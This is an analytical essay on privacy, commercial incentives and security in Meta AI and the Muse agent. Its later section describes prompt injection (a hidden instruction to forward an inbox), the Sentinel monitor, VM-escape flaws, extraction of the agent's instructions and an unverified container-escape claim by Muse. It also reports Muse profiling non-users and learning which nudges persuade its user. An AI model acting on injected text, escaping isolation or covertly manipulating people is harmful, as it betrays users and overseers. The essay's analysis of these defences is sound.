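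WhatsApp groups can block the assistant with a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy, which applies to both @Meta AI and side chats. Side chats are also unavailable in conversations with disappearing messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) states as a principle that people must be able to prevent AI features from using their most sensitive chats.

However, the setting is off until somebody turns it on, separately for each chat. By default, any group member can turn it off again, although an administrator can reserve that power. In a chat between two people, neither can stop the other from changing it. WhatsApp shows a notice in the chat when someone changes the setting. EFF explains that the setting also stops members from exporting the chat and stops photos from downloading automatically. A family that uses it to keep the assistant out therefore can't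 have holiday pictures saved automatically to everyone's phones.

Members of a WhatsApp group can block side chats without losing the group, but nothing prompts them to think about it. Someone who doesn't know that side chats exist has no reason to look for the setting that blocks them.

### Rumors about group chats

Many people have heard of Advanced Chat Privacy through a false claim. After WhatsApp introduced the setting in April 2025, a viral post said that Meta's AI could read the private conversations of anyone who didn't switch it on. EFF explained that Meta AI sees a conversation only when somebody in it uses an AI feature.

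The rumor returned in June 2026, when Hart van Nederland's *Kettingbericht gaat rond op WhatsApp* (2026) reported on a Dutch chain message claiming that Meta AI had been reading group chats since the previous Saturday. Nothing had changed that Saturday. Meta AI had been in the Dutch version of WhatsApp for more than a year, and it received messages only when somebody called on it. The article added that it was not entirely clear which messages Meta AI received in that case.

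The people who believed these messages thought that Meta saw more than it did, while the people in the Discover feed thought that strangers saw less than they did. Better publicity about risks would have helped the Discover users but might have made the WhatsApp rumor worse. Both groups needed an accurate account of who can see what, preferably on the screen where it matters. Meta already does this with its "Memory updated" notices. Users would learn more from a similar notice when a chat about pottery starts to affect their advertisements than from an email sent in October 2025.

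These episodes don't show how common such mistakes are. People forward chain messages just in case they're true, and reporters picked the most embarrassing posts from Discover. A good survey would show people a particular chat and ask who can read it, whether it will affect the advertisements they see, and whether a friend could ask the assistant to summarize it. Researchers could then check the answers against Meta's rules. Asking people whether they feel well informed would be much less useful, because they can be mistaken without knowing it, as the man who wrote "keep this private" presumably was before he saw his own posts.

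Users can roughly check how much an assistant has kept about them. Fowler, in *Your AI chatbot keeps a file on you*, suggests typing "roast me based on my chat history" into Meta AI or ChatGPT. If the insults are accurate, the assistant has kept a good deal. But the test only shows what the assistant can bring up in a reply, which may differ from what Meta's advertising systems have inferred.

### Health questions

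People are most likely to regret sharing too much when they are worried about their health, and Meta encourages them to ask its AI health questions. When Meta launched Muse Spark, it called health one of the top reasons people turn to AI and pointed to its work with physicians.

Meta also warns on its help pages that an AI's response may be inaccurate and "should not be used to make important decisions". Somebody who asks whether a chest pain can wait until Monday is making an important decision. The warning is sensible, but it appears in a list of notes under instructions for deleting chats, so few people with a medical question are likely to see it.

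Consent depends partly on whether people know how good the assistant's medical advice is, because they weigh what they reveal against what they expect to get. A patient who agrees to an operation should likewise know how likely it is to work as well as what could go wrong. If people overrate the assistant's advice, they will share more details than the advice justifies.

The evidence on Muse Spark's quality is mixed. It came first on HealthBench Hard in Meta's tests, but it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by less than three percentage points, according to *Life After Llama*, and got less than half of the available marks.

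CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* covers a broader study, in which two experts from each field rated how problematic chatbots' answers were. The researchers worded their questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation or bad advice. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it probably produces a higher failure rate than a parent asking about a fever would see. The study also can't show how well Muse Spark would have done.

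In the Independent on Saturday's *Zuckerberg's new Meta AI app gets personal in a very creepy way* (2025), Fowler reported that Meta said it tried to keep sensitive topics out of the app's memory, but that the app recorded fertility and payday loans in his tests. Meta still does not list the topics that the assistant remembers only when a user asks it to, so users can't know in advance whether fertility is one of them.

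In 2025, the closest Fowler could get to an unsaved chat was using the Meta AI website without logging in. By April 2026, people needed a Meta account to use Muse Spark, so that option was apparently no longer available.

Users got a better option the next month. On May 13, Meta said it was rolling out Incognito Chat on WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026) describes the move as intended to ease worries about sensitive information. Meta promises that it cannot read these conversations, does not save them, and makes the messages disappear by default. If that is true, it also can't use them for training or advertisements.

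Meta gave health issues, loan details and career advice as examples of what people might want to ask about in private. According to Quartz, Alice Newton-Rex, a vice president at WhatsApp, said the mode runs on the model Meta released in April, while earlier private features used smaller ones. People can therefore choose privacy without having to use a much weaker model.

Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said that Incognito Chat would handle only text at launch and would decline or redirect some kinds of questions. Yet in April Meta had advertised Muse Spark partly for health questions that involve images and charts. Someone who wanted to share a photo of a rash or a page of blood results could not, at first, do so in the mode Meta recommended for sensitive questions.

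### What the controls do and don't do

Meta AI users have more controls than they had in 2025. Most are in the app's settings, under "Data & privacy", where users can also export their information. The table lists the main controls as of 2026.

| Control | What it does | What it doesn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a remembered detail, in settings or by typing "Forget that I'm a vegan" | Removes the detail from the list of memories | Delete the chat it came from; Meta AI may still mention the detail if it came up recently |
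| Delete all chats and media | Clears the user's history and generated pictures | Remove the user's public videos, or other people's videos that include the user |
| Remove a public video | Takes it off the feeds and the user's profile | Delete the user's own copy, which they can post again |
| Delete media that includes you | Removes pictures and videos that others made of the user | Stop people from making new ones |
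| Unfollow someone | Stops that person from making new media of the user, unless everyone may | Remove what the person has already made |
| Incognito Chat | Keeps a conversation from being saved or, Meta says, read | Protect ordinary chats, including earlier ones |
| Advanced Chat Privacy on WhatsApp | Keeps @Meta AI and side chats out of one conversation | Stop a member from taking a screenshot or turning the setting off |
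| Turn off location on the phone | Stops the phone from supplying its location | Stop Meta from estimating location from activity on its apps |
| Switch off personalization based on other businesses' records | Keeps those records out of Meta AI's answers | Stop Meta from collecting them |
| Object to AI training, in some regions | Limits what Meta may train on | Cover photos of the objector that other people post |
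| Change ad preferences | Affects which advertisements appear | Stop Meta from using chats to choose them |

The control over memory is the clearest of these. Meta lets people delete a stored detail by asking in ordinary language, much as they can with the Muse agent. But few people who do this will think to delete the original chat as well.

On its page about deleting all chats, Meta explains what users will no longer see, such as conversations in the History section. It doesn't say there how soon the chats leave its servers, or whether it also deletes the conclusions it drew from them. If Ana deletes her chat about Ben's present, she may reasonably want to know whether she will still see ads for clay.

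Most of the controls work only after the user has shared something. Incognito Chat is the main exception for ordinary questions, and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) recommends it over a normal chat for sensitive ones. But users have to choose it before starting, and they don't always know how personal a conversation will become. A question about running shoes can lead to one about knee pain, and then to one about feeling miserable because they can't run.

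Meta could make Incognito Chat the default. That would protect people who never open a settings menu, but it would also annoy many of them. Someone with asthma who asks about exercise every week doesn't want to explain the asthma each time, and an assistant that forgets everything can't do what Meta promised in its vegan example. A reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to suggest switching when a conversation turns to health or money, which a model like Muse Spark can easily detect.

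### What refusing costs

People who don't want Meta to use their chats for advertising no longer have to give up Meta AI, because they can use Incognito Chat. This is an improvement, but Meta doesn't save these conversations, so Meta AI can't remember them later.

Some people would like Meta AI to remember that they have two children without letting that detail influence their advertisements. Meta AI has no setting for this, but building one should be possible, since Meta promises the same separation for the Muse agent. Meta's reason for treating the two products differently is therefore more likely commercial than technical.

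Meta evidently did not need the income from using chats to choose advertisements in order to offer Meta AI. It offered the assistant for more than two years before it began using chats this way, and throughout that time it showed people advertisements based on what they did elsewhere on its apps. A commercial reason can still be fair, since running a large model costs money, Meta AI is free, and nobody is entitled to a free assistant on whatever terms they like. The extra income may also help pay for better models.

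People cannot avoid the assistant just by not downloading the app. Webwise's *Explained*, a guide for people in Ireland, notes that WhatsApp had no option to hide or disable Meta AI. An unused button does not send anyone's messages to Meta, so the lack of an option matters more where the assistant shares a search bar with ordinary search. A person looking for an old conversation there could send the assistant a question by mistake.

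Meta could find out fairly easily whether people agree to the use of their chats for advertising. It already requires new users to choose a username at sign-up. On the same screen, it could ask whether it may use their conversations to choose their advertisements, with "yes" and "no" buttons of the same size, and give them the same assistant either way. Meta might lose some income, and the amount would depend on how many people had gone along with the practice only because nobody asked them.

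## Whether shopping recommendations serve the buyer

Even if Meta let Ana keep her chats out of its advertising systems, she would still have to wonder why Meta AI suggested one present for Ben over another. Most customers would like to know that a shop assistant earns commission before they take the assistant's advice, even though the advice may be excellent.

### From a request to a product link

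Meta was testing product suggestions before it released Muse Spark. In March 2026, some people in the United States could ask for a product on the Meta AI website and get a scrollable row of cards. *Meta Tests AI Shopping Feature in Chatbot for US Users* (Ticong, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that each card had a picture, the brand, the price, a link to the retailer and a few bullet points explaining the choice. Users could not pay inside the chat and had to buy the product on the retailer's site.

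Shopping mode, which also draws on creators' posts, probably grew out of this test. With the May 12 update, Meta let people search Facebook Marketplace, where users sell things locally, along with products from the rest of the internet. A map shows where each listing is, and users can filter the results by price, style or distance. People can also type @ and the name of a brand or creator to browse that account's public content and scroll through products in a grid.

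Ana could therefore see a new set of pottery tools from an online shop next to a used set a mile away. The used set may be much cheaper, and private sellers rarely have an advertising budget. The Marketplace search is the part of the update that most clearly helps buyers, though it also helps Meta, which owns Marketplace.

When Ana asks for "a present for a potter" instead of a brand she has already chosen, Meta AI has to pick a few products out of thousands, and she probably won't look far past the first ones it shows. Some products may be excluded before the ranking starts. Zuckerberg said in January that Meta's shopping tools would find the right products from "the businesses in our catalog", which would leave out a potter's supply shop that isn't in the catalog, however good its products are. Searching the wider internet should reduce this problem, but Meta has not explained how it selects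 products from there.

In Bloomberg's test of the March version, a request for puffer jackets brought up women's styles suited to New York, based on the user's location and a guess at gender from the user's name. Location is useful for choosing a coat, but the guess at gender will be wrong for some people and irrelevant when a woman is buying a jacket for her husband. Any online shop could get both details from a delivery address, so neither requires a social network. Bloomberg tested the feature before Muse Spark came out, so shopping mode may use more than this.

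### Three ways to rank a present

Meta AI could rank products by how well they suit the buyer, how much their sellers pay, or how likely the buyer is to buy them. In an invented example, it has found three presents for Ben. Each has a "fit" score from 0 to 10 for how pleased Ana and Ben would be with it a month later.

| Product | Price | Fit | Fee rate | Fee per sale | Chance that Ana buys it if she sees it |
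|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming tools | $32 | 9 | 3% | $0.96 | 8% |
| Beginner's kit | $48 | 5 | 15% | $7.20 | 6% |
| Novelty mug | $18 | 4 | 5% | $0.90 | 14% |

The tools suit Ben best. The mug is the most likely to be bought, because it is cheap and funny. The beginner's kit pays the highest fee, although Ben already makes pots and doesn't need it.

A company that wanted only income would rank products by multiplying the fee by the chance of a sale. For every 100 times it showed each product to somebody like Ana, it could expect $43.20 from the kit, $12.60 from the mug and $7.68 from the tools, so it would rank the tools last even though they are the best present.

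Few companies would rank by income alone, since customers would eventually notice. A more realistic formula mixes the two:

score = F + w × E

Here F is the fit, E is the expected fee income in dollars per 100 showings, and w is the weight that the company gives to income. If w is zero, the tools come first. The kit overtakes them once w passes about 0.11, where a dollar of expected income counts as much as roughly a ninth of a point of fit, but Ana would see the same cards either way.

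If every seller paid 5%, the expected income would be $14.40 for the kit, $12.80 for the tools and $12.60 for the mug. The kit would rank above the tools only if the weight exceeded 2.5, about 22 times the previous threshold. A uniform rate still favors expensive products a little, but it removes most of the reason to favor a particular seller.

The likelihood of a purchase is a reasonable guide to what to recommend, because people often buy things that suit them. It fails when a product looks better on its product card than it does at home. A company could correct for this by counting returns or by checking whether people who followed its recommendations came back and asked for more.

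### What Meta has disclosed

As of March, Meta had not said whether it collected referral fees on purchases made through the chatbot's links. It also declined to comment on whether its advertisers got priority, according to Ticong. In its April and May announcements, Meta described what shopping mode can show but did not explain how it ranks the products or whether any seller pays. Li told investors in April that commissions were a possible source of income.

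Outsiders don't know whether Meta earns income from these recommendations or, if it does, how much that income affects the rankings. This lack of disclosure doesn't show that Meta takes payment, since it may just want to stay free to do so later. But if shopping mode ranks products purely by how well they fit the buyer, saying so would be an easy way for Meta to win people's trust.

In May 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta AI would eventually make money through ads or subscriptions. That October, Meta told Roytburg that ads would not appear inside conversations with the chatbot, but it presented this as part of what its AI work was focused on at the time. When Bloomberg asked whether Meta would start showing ads in the chatbot, a spokesperson replied, "We don't have plans to share," McNamee reported.

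The October statement appears to have remained true until at least late July 2026. On Meta's earnings call that month, Li went through the newer places where the company shows ads and mentioned Threads and WhatsApp's Status feature, but not Meta AI. This is indirect evidence, but executives usually tell investors about new places to sell ads. Meta had also just launched Meta One, a subscription with extra AI features, so it was already trying an alternative to advertising.

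Even if Meta keeps ads out of chats, it can still earn money from them in other ways, such as referral fees. A product card that earns Meta a fee can look exactly like one that doesn't.

### Creators who earn a commission

Sellers can also pay the people whose posts shopping mode draws on. Particle.news' *Meta Brings Native Affiliate Shopping and AI Tools to Instagram and Facebook* (2026) describes a program that lets adult creators with at least 1,000 followers tag up to 30 products in an Instagram Reel. On Facebook, creators can tag products from partners such as Amazon and earn a commission on sales. The brands set the commission rates, and Meta says it takes no cut for now.

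The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) told retailers that this turns creators into "a decentralized, performance-driven sales force". It also reminded them that the Federal Trade Commission expects creators to disclose commissions in plain words, such as "ad", where people can't easily miss them.

Ana may not see a disclosure in a Reel's caption if she comes across the product in Meta AI's grid. Meta did not say in its May update whether products in the grid carry a label when the creator earns money from them. Ana could also miss the disclosure if Meta AI summarized the Reel and left out the commission.

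Commissions can distort the advice even if Meta ranks everything fairly. If creators earn 15% on kits and 3% on tools, they have a good reason to make more videos about kits. Meta AI might then find ten enthusiastic posts about kits and one about tools, and reasonably treat kits as more popular with potters.

This weakens Meta's argument that suggestions from people a user follows are worth more than anonymous web pages. A potter who has used the same tools for years is probably a better adviser than a shop's website, but one who tags 30 products in a single video is acting more like a shop.

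### A fee on what Muse buys

The Muse agent can make purchases itself. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, which covered Meta's October 21 earnings call, that shopping was the agent's most common use and that the average purchase was over $200. Zuckerberg said Meta would charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale.

*Meta's Muse AI*, by Sunny K S, quotes Zuckerberg telling an analyst that Meta will start making money from Muse "somewhat sooner" than it usually does with a new product. His reasons were the cost of computing and the amount of shopping people were already doing through Muse.

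Meta can collect the transaction fee without using the chat to choose an ad, so the fee is compatible with its promise to keep Muse conversations away from its advertising systems. That makes the fee better for privacy than advertising, though it may be worse for the quality of the advice. Ana can ignore a labeled ad, but if an agent buys the present for her, she may never see the products it didn't choose.

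Meta would need a lot of these purchases. Zuckerberg said that the company's apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user and that he expected Muse to earn more. In September he had spoken of a small fee. If the fee were 2%, a person would have to spend $15,000 a year through Muse, or make 75 purchases of $200, for Meta to earn $300. At 5%, it would take $6,000, or 30 purchases. Subscriptions would cover part of the total, but Meta would still want Muse to handle a large share of what a household buys, and it would earn no fee when Muse persuaded a user to repair an old kettle instead of replacing it.

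Whether the recommendations serve the buyer depends largely on whether all sellers pay the same rate. In July Zuckerberg said he expected more of Meta's agent products to work like its advertising system, in which businesses pay only when they get results. He added that this would eventually allow an auction for computing power, but he did not say that sellers would bid for a place in Muse's recommendations. If they could, the beginner's kit, with its 15% fee, would again rank first.

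Meta also works for the sellers. More than a million businesses use its business agents each week to talk to customers or complete sales. Meta and partners including Shopify and Walmart are developing the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a shopper's agent deals with a seller's. Muse can negotiate for its user, so it may negotiate with another agent that Meta runs. Meta would then have the same conflict of interest as a broker who represents both the buyer and the seller of a house, with the seller paying the fee.

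Li gave investors an example from Brazil, where the car rental company Movida uses a Meta agent to take bookings on WhatsApp. Over one month, daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher than in the same period a year earlier. The increase benefits Movida, though changes other than the agent may explain some or all of it. The figure doesn't show whether customers got a better car or a lower price.

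Zuckerberg's answer, given about the business agents, is that Meta was not trying to maximize sales in the near term. Meta does have some reason to take the long view, because anyone who regrets a $200 purchase will hesitate to let Muse make another. But people notice bad purchases more easily than ones they missed, so if the kit is decent, Ana will probably never find out about the tools.

### Ads in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode

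OpenAI took a more traditional approach in February 2026, when it began showing ads in ChatGPT to American adults on its free and cheapest plans. According to DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, the ads appear at the bottom of the chat, relate to the conversation and do not influence the answers. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported the expansion to Europe in late August.

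In October OpenAI announced a test of ads with pictures, which would first appear when people generated images. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company said it would keep the ads visually distinct from the user's own images. Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans don't see ads, so people can pay to avoid this conflict of interest.

OpenAI also plans to test more conversational ads but hasn't said when. A reader can easily tell a box marked "sponsored" from the answer above it, but the difference will be harder to see if the reader can chat with the ad. In The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026), researchers including Carlos Diaz Ruiz of the Hanken School of Economics warn that sponsored conversations could affect people's trust.

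Google shows ads in AI Mode, its conversational search feature, which is unrelated to the Facebook tab of the same name. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) reported that ads appeared for 29.45% of commercial queries in Google's AI Mode and 25.94% in ChatGPT. It also found that 88% of advertisers were not cited in the answer next to their ad. KampaignLab is a marketing site, so these figures are best taken as rough.

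The 88% is mildly reassuring, because more advertisers should have appeared in the answers if buying an ad also bought a mention. But the figure doesn't show whether the other 12% earned their mention or paid for it. A better test would compare answers to the same question before and after a company started advertising.

Labels also let outsiders check what a company is doing. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees the ads. An undisclosed payment that moved a product from fourth place to first would be much harder to study.

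OpenAI and Google both offered checkout before Meta did. EMARKETER's *Meta tests AI shopping tool* compared Meta's March test, which sent buyers to other websites, with OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people complete a purchase inside ChatGPT. Before the 2025 holidays, Google had introduced a checkout run by an AI agent and an agent that could call nearby stores.

Sellers can also try to influence an assistant without paying for placement. Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* tells retailers that they can add "conversational attributes" to their product descriptions to match the way people now search. This could help Ana if the toolmaker wrote that its set was for people with a year's experience. But any assistant that relies on sellers' own descriptions could also favor whichever shop writes the most flattering ones.

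### Clicks, purchases and satisfaction

Meta has published some figures on the effects of its systems learning more about people, mostly in advertising. On the July call, Li said that new models of users' interests, combined with other changes to how Meta ranks ads, had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7%. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants a person to take, often a purchase.

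Other results were much smaller. Early pilots on Instagram that used language models to understand people's preferences raised conversions in apps by 1%. A new, faster ranking system for Reels that drew on more of each user's history increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%. That is a lot of sessions on an app with 2 billion daily users, but an individual would hardly notice it.

These figures suggest that personal data helps Meta predict what people will click on and buy. In the example of the three presents, the novelty mug ranks first on this measure. Li did not report whether people kept what they bought or were later glad they had bought it. Meta also changed several things at once, so the figures can't show how much the extra personal data contributed. None of them comes from Meta AI or measures the quality of its shopping advice.

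They also don't distinguish a better match from a better sales pitch. Meta AI can give reasons for its suggestions, and an assistant that knows its user can choose the reasons that will persuade them. If Ana once mentioned that she hates to seem stingy, it could describe the $48 kit as the generous choice. It could also compliment her on knowing Ben so well. This would make her more likely to buy the kit without making Ben like it any more.

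Researchers could test whether personal explanations make an assistant more helpful or only more persuasive by recommending the same product to people with either a general or a personal explanation. If the personal explanation led to more purchases but no more satisfaction a month later, it would have made the assistant only more persuasive. Another experiment could mix sponsored products into the suggestions, labeled in some trials and unlabeled in others, and ask people to identify them.

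It is harder to test from outside how much weight Meta gives to payment, but a brand could try by raising the commission on one of its products from 3% to 15% for a month while keeping the price the same. People with similar accounts would ask Meta AI for that kind of product every day. If the product moved up in the recommendations within hours, the higher commission would be the likely cause, but a slow rise over the month might only mean that creators had made more videos about it.

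## Whether isolation and encryption answer the concern

The Muse agent needs a way to pay if it is to buy Ben's present on its own, and it also needs Ana's email and calendar to plan his birthday dinner. Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* that Muse has to take in more personal data than any of Meta's other apps. Meta has also given Muse stronger protections than Meta AI has, and these are the company's fullest answer to the privacy objection.

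Muse can use what a person has saved on Instagram. In Meta's launch example, it turns a saved recipe reel into a grocery list, suggests a menu for a dinner party and remembers the guests' dietary restrictions. This is easier to defend than showing strangers' posts in Meta AI's answers, because the user saved the reel and chose to connect the account. But the guests who told the user about their dietary restrictions did not choose to share them with Meta.

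### What happens when Muse does a job

Suppose Ana asks Muse to find an evening for the dinner, invite six people and order the trimming tools. Muse does this on a virtual machine, a software-defined computer in Meta's data center that Meta keeps separate from others on the same hardware. Each user has one. Ana's holds her files, her conversations with the agent and her logins for connected services, and another user's agent should not be able to access it.

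Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse and the tools it runs are inside a container, while the services that guard passwords and look for attacks run outside it on the same machine. Muse can act as administrator inside the container, but that gives it no power over the rest of the machine. Sheasha writes that the team designed the system to assume that the agent may be under attack.

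One such attack is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent will read. A reply to Ana's invitation might contain an invisible instruction for Muse to forward her whole inbox to a stranger. Meta trained the model to recognize such instructions and added separate programs that screen what it reads. Neither measure will catch every attempt, so Meta also limited what the agent can do if an attack succeeds.

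Muse never sees passwords. The investor newsletter UncoverAlpha (2026) explains in *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* that the agent holds only a stand-in for each login. A separate service swaps in the real one as the request leaves the machine, so an attacker who got Muse to reveal Ana's email login would receive a useless string of characters. At a shop she hasn't used before, Muse pays with a card number that works only for that shop and amount. Its email connection also filters out password-reset links and one-time codes, because anyone who reads them can take over many of a person's other accounts.

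Meta also put a second agent, Sentinel, on the same machine to check everything Muse tries to send out. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Sentinel can allow a request, block it or ask the user. Executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Sentinel therefore takes account of what each tool has read. A tool that has read none of Ana's personal data can look up the price of clay without asking her, but once it has read her guest list, its requests go through the approval process again. Muse also asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and keeps a log of its actions.

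Agents can do damage even when nobody is attacking them. Axios recalled that Meta's Summer Yue lost files from her Mac to a different agent, OpenClaw, after giving it access to her email. Muse normally works on its own machine in the cloud, so it can't reach the user's computer. But in late September Meta announced a feature that lets Muse operate apps on a user's Mac, as XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) noted.

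Two more protections, the training opt-out and the promise to keep Muse data out of Meta's advertising systems, restrict the company itself. Outsiders can test whether Muse sees a password, but they can't inspect the advertising systems, so users have to trust Meta to keep that promise.

### How well the isolation works

Some users have inspected the environments Meta gave them. XenoSpectrum reported that one, Rohan Adwankar, found a container within a virtual machine, which matches Meta's description. He examined only his own environment, so others may differ in detail.

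The machine is less self-contained than "your own computer" suggests. Meta runs the agent's web browser in a separate environment and the language model in another. Sheasha writes that the virtual machine sends out "limited data" for inference (running the model) and telemetry (reports on how the system is working). When Muse writes Ana's invitation, the virtual machine has to send the text Muse is working from to the servers that run the model.

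Data can also leave because the user asks for it. James (2026), in *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem*, told Muse to archive every file it could see and send the archive to his Google Drive. The archive unpacked to 6.8 gigabytes and included memory files, activity logs and Meta's internal documentation. Muse also made a claim about escaping its container, which James did not verify. Meta says it intends users to have this access to files. The access helps users who want to know what the agent has recorded, but James's export also shows how much data could leave at once if an attacker tricked both Muse and Sentinel, or if a tired user approved the wrong request.

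The best evidence of a weakness in the isolation comes from inside Meta. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) draws on internal posts, security documents and an anonymous source at the company. In the weeks before the launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws in the software that separates the virtual machines. Such a flaw might let an agent break out of its own machine and reach the system that runs that machine, or other people's machines. According to the source and the documents, at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal Meta databases.

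Meta began the repair work on August 27, 12 days before the launch, and the problem was serious enough to reach Zuckerberg. Engineers reduced what the agents could reach on Meta's network and restricted where the machines running them could connect. In a post on September 18, three Meta executives acknowledged "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes", referring to the Linux software that runs the machines. They wrote that the work had taken a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it may have continued after the launch.

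Koebler's source went further, calling the protections "half-baked" and saying that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. That is one person's account of what colleagues believe. The evidence for the flaws themselves is stronger, but Meta found them before the launch, which is the purpose of testing, and Koebler noted that such a security push is not unusual before a major release. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. Meta pays outside researchers up to $300,000 for finding a way out of a virtual machine and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection against a single user.

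### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Even perfect isolation between users would not keep Meta out. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), David Singleton, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Wired that company policy forbids looking inside a user's machine but that Meta technically could. The policy protects users only as long as Meta follows it, and Meta can change it.

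On WhatsApp, Meta has already tried to build something stronger. Chats there are end-to-end encrypted, but an AI model can't summarize messages that it can't read. Private Processing is meant to let the model read them without letting Meta do so. In outline, it works like this:

1. The user's phone contacts a server and checks which software is running there. It relies on an attestation, a report signed by the server's hardware.
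2. The phone releases the key to the messages only if the report matches a version of the software that outsiders can inspect.
3. The model reads the messages inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that is supposed to keep out even the server's owner.
4. The phone receives the summary, and the server does not keep the messages.

Meta requires that any attempt to weaken the system either stop it from working or be publicly discoverable. sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) lists a further requirement, that an attacker cannot target one person without compromising the whole system. This is valuable for a journalist or a politician, because an attacker who has to break into the whole system is more likely to be noticed.

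The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, all of which Meta has since patched. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that sealed hardware is not enough by itself, because anything the attestation leaves out can become a weakness. For example, if the attestation identified a program but not its settings file, somebody at Meta could change the settings to save a copy of every message, and the phone would not detect the change.

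NCC Group (2025), another security company, reviewed the summary feature while Meta was still changing the code. It did not examine the services of Cloudflare and Fastly, which play key roles in the system, or those of the chipmakers AMD and NVIDIA. Users therefore still have to trust several companies. But they have much more evidence than a policy alone would give them, since two teams of specialists have examined the system and Meta has fixed serious problems that one team found.

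### The promised Confidential VM

Meta plans to apply a similar idea to the whole Muse agent. Muse Confidential VM would encrypt everything on the virtual machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds, stored on their own device, so that even Meta could not read the data. According to UncoverAlpha, Zuckerberg helped recruit Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Signal, to build it. Meta has said it will give the design and source code to external auditors and allow a continuous public audit after the release.

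In September, Meta promised Confidential VM for "later this year". TIME reported on October 6 that it was not yet available, and it is unconfirmed whether Meta has released it since. Until Meta ships it, only company policy prevents Meta from accessing a user's machine.

Protecting Muse's data this way would also be harder than protecting message summaries. Private Processing can discard a conversation after responding, whereas Muse has to store information for years and work while its user is asleep. Since the model runs outside the user's machine, Meta would have to protect the text in transit too. A user who loses the encryption key might lose everything Muse has stored, because Meta could hardly restore data it cannot read.

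Encryption would cover Muse's copy of the data but not the original. If Ana saves a pottery reel on Instagram and Muse uses it, encryption could prevent Meta from seeing what Muse did with the reel, but Meta would still know from Instagram that she had saved it.

### A page for every person in the user's life

In October 2026, Wired and TIME described what Muse does with the information on its machine, based on the agent's internal instructions. Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, had extracted the instructions and given them to Wired. The two accounts largely agree, and Meta did not dispute TIME's findings.

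Meta instructs Muse to keep "a page for every person in the user's life", according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which summarizes Wired's report. That includes relatives, partners, friends, colleagues and people the user follows. Muse updates the pages every hour from the chats, messages and emails it has read. Each page can have these headings:

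- Facts
- History
- The relationship
- In common
- Open Threads
- Strengthening

TIME found that Muse also records how people met, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" within a group of friends. These pages can include people who don't use Muse.

Ben's page might give his birthday and the date of his divorce, and say that he is looking for a flat. It might mention a quarrel with another guest under "Open Threads" and suggest under "Strengthening" that Ana ask how the flat-hunting is going. Much of this would make her a more attentive friend and help her seat the guests.

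Meta tells Muse to use only the evidence it has, and treats an invented detail as worse than a missing one. This sensible rule protects Ben from some false claims, but not from true claims, which he may mind more.

Nobody needs permission to keep notes about their friends, but people who do so choose what to write down. Ana may only have wanted help with her email, and the result is a file on everyone who writes to her. Ben can't read or correct his page, and he probably doesn't know it exists. If ten of his friends use Muse, there may be ten such pages. The separate machines do help him here, because Meta says that one person's agent cannot read another's data.

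Every night, Muse analyzes the day's conversations, tries to infer goals that the user has "not said out loud", and works out which prompts succeed. One example in its instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." The Muse Wonder models may make Muse's user profiles richer because they help agents remember details, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026).

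Some people want an agent to give them a late reminder to stretch. The same knowledge would also be useful for selling things, and Meta plans to earn a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. Neither report shows that Meta uses the profiles to encourage purchases. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, worries about what AI systems infer, right or wrong. A wrong guess that Ana is short of money could lead Muse to show her worse presents, while a correct one would reveal something she had chosen not to mention.

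### Lessons that leave the machine

Some of what Muse learns goes to Meta. According to one instruction quoted by TIME, agents on many machines "teach each other through shared lessons". Before sharing a lesson, such as one about when nudges are most persuasive, an agent is supposed to remove names and other identifying information. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one person's machine to another.

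How much this matters depends on the lesson. "Short reminders work better in the evening" identifies nobody, but a lesson about a recently divorced potter organizing a move to a small town might identify Ben without naming him. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified many Hacker News users from descriptions like that. TIME reported the instructions but no sample of the lessons, so it is unclear how general the lessons are in practice.

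In the replies TIME quoted, Meta did not say whether opting out of training also stops the lessons, or whether the lessons would continue under Confidential VM. If they did, Meta would still receive information derived from a machine it could not open.

### Asking Muse to forget

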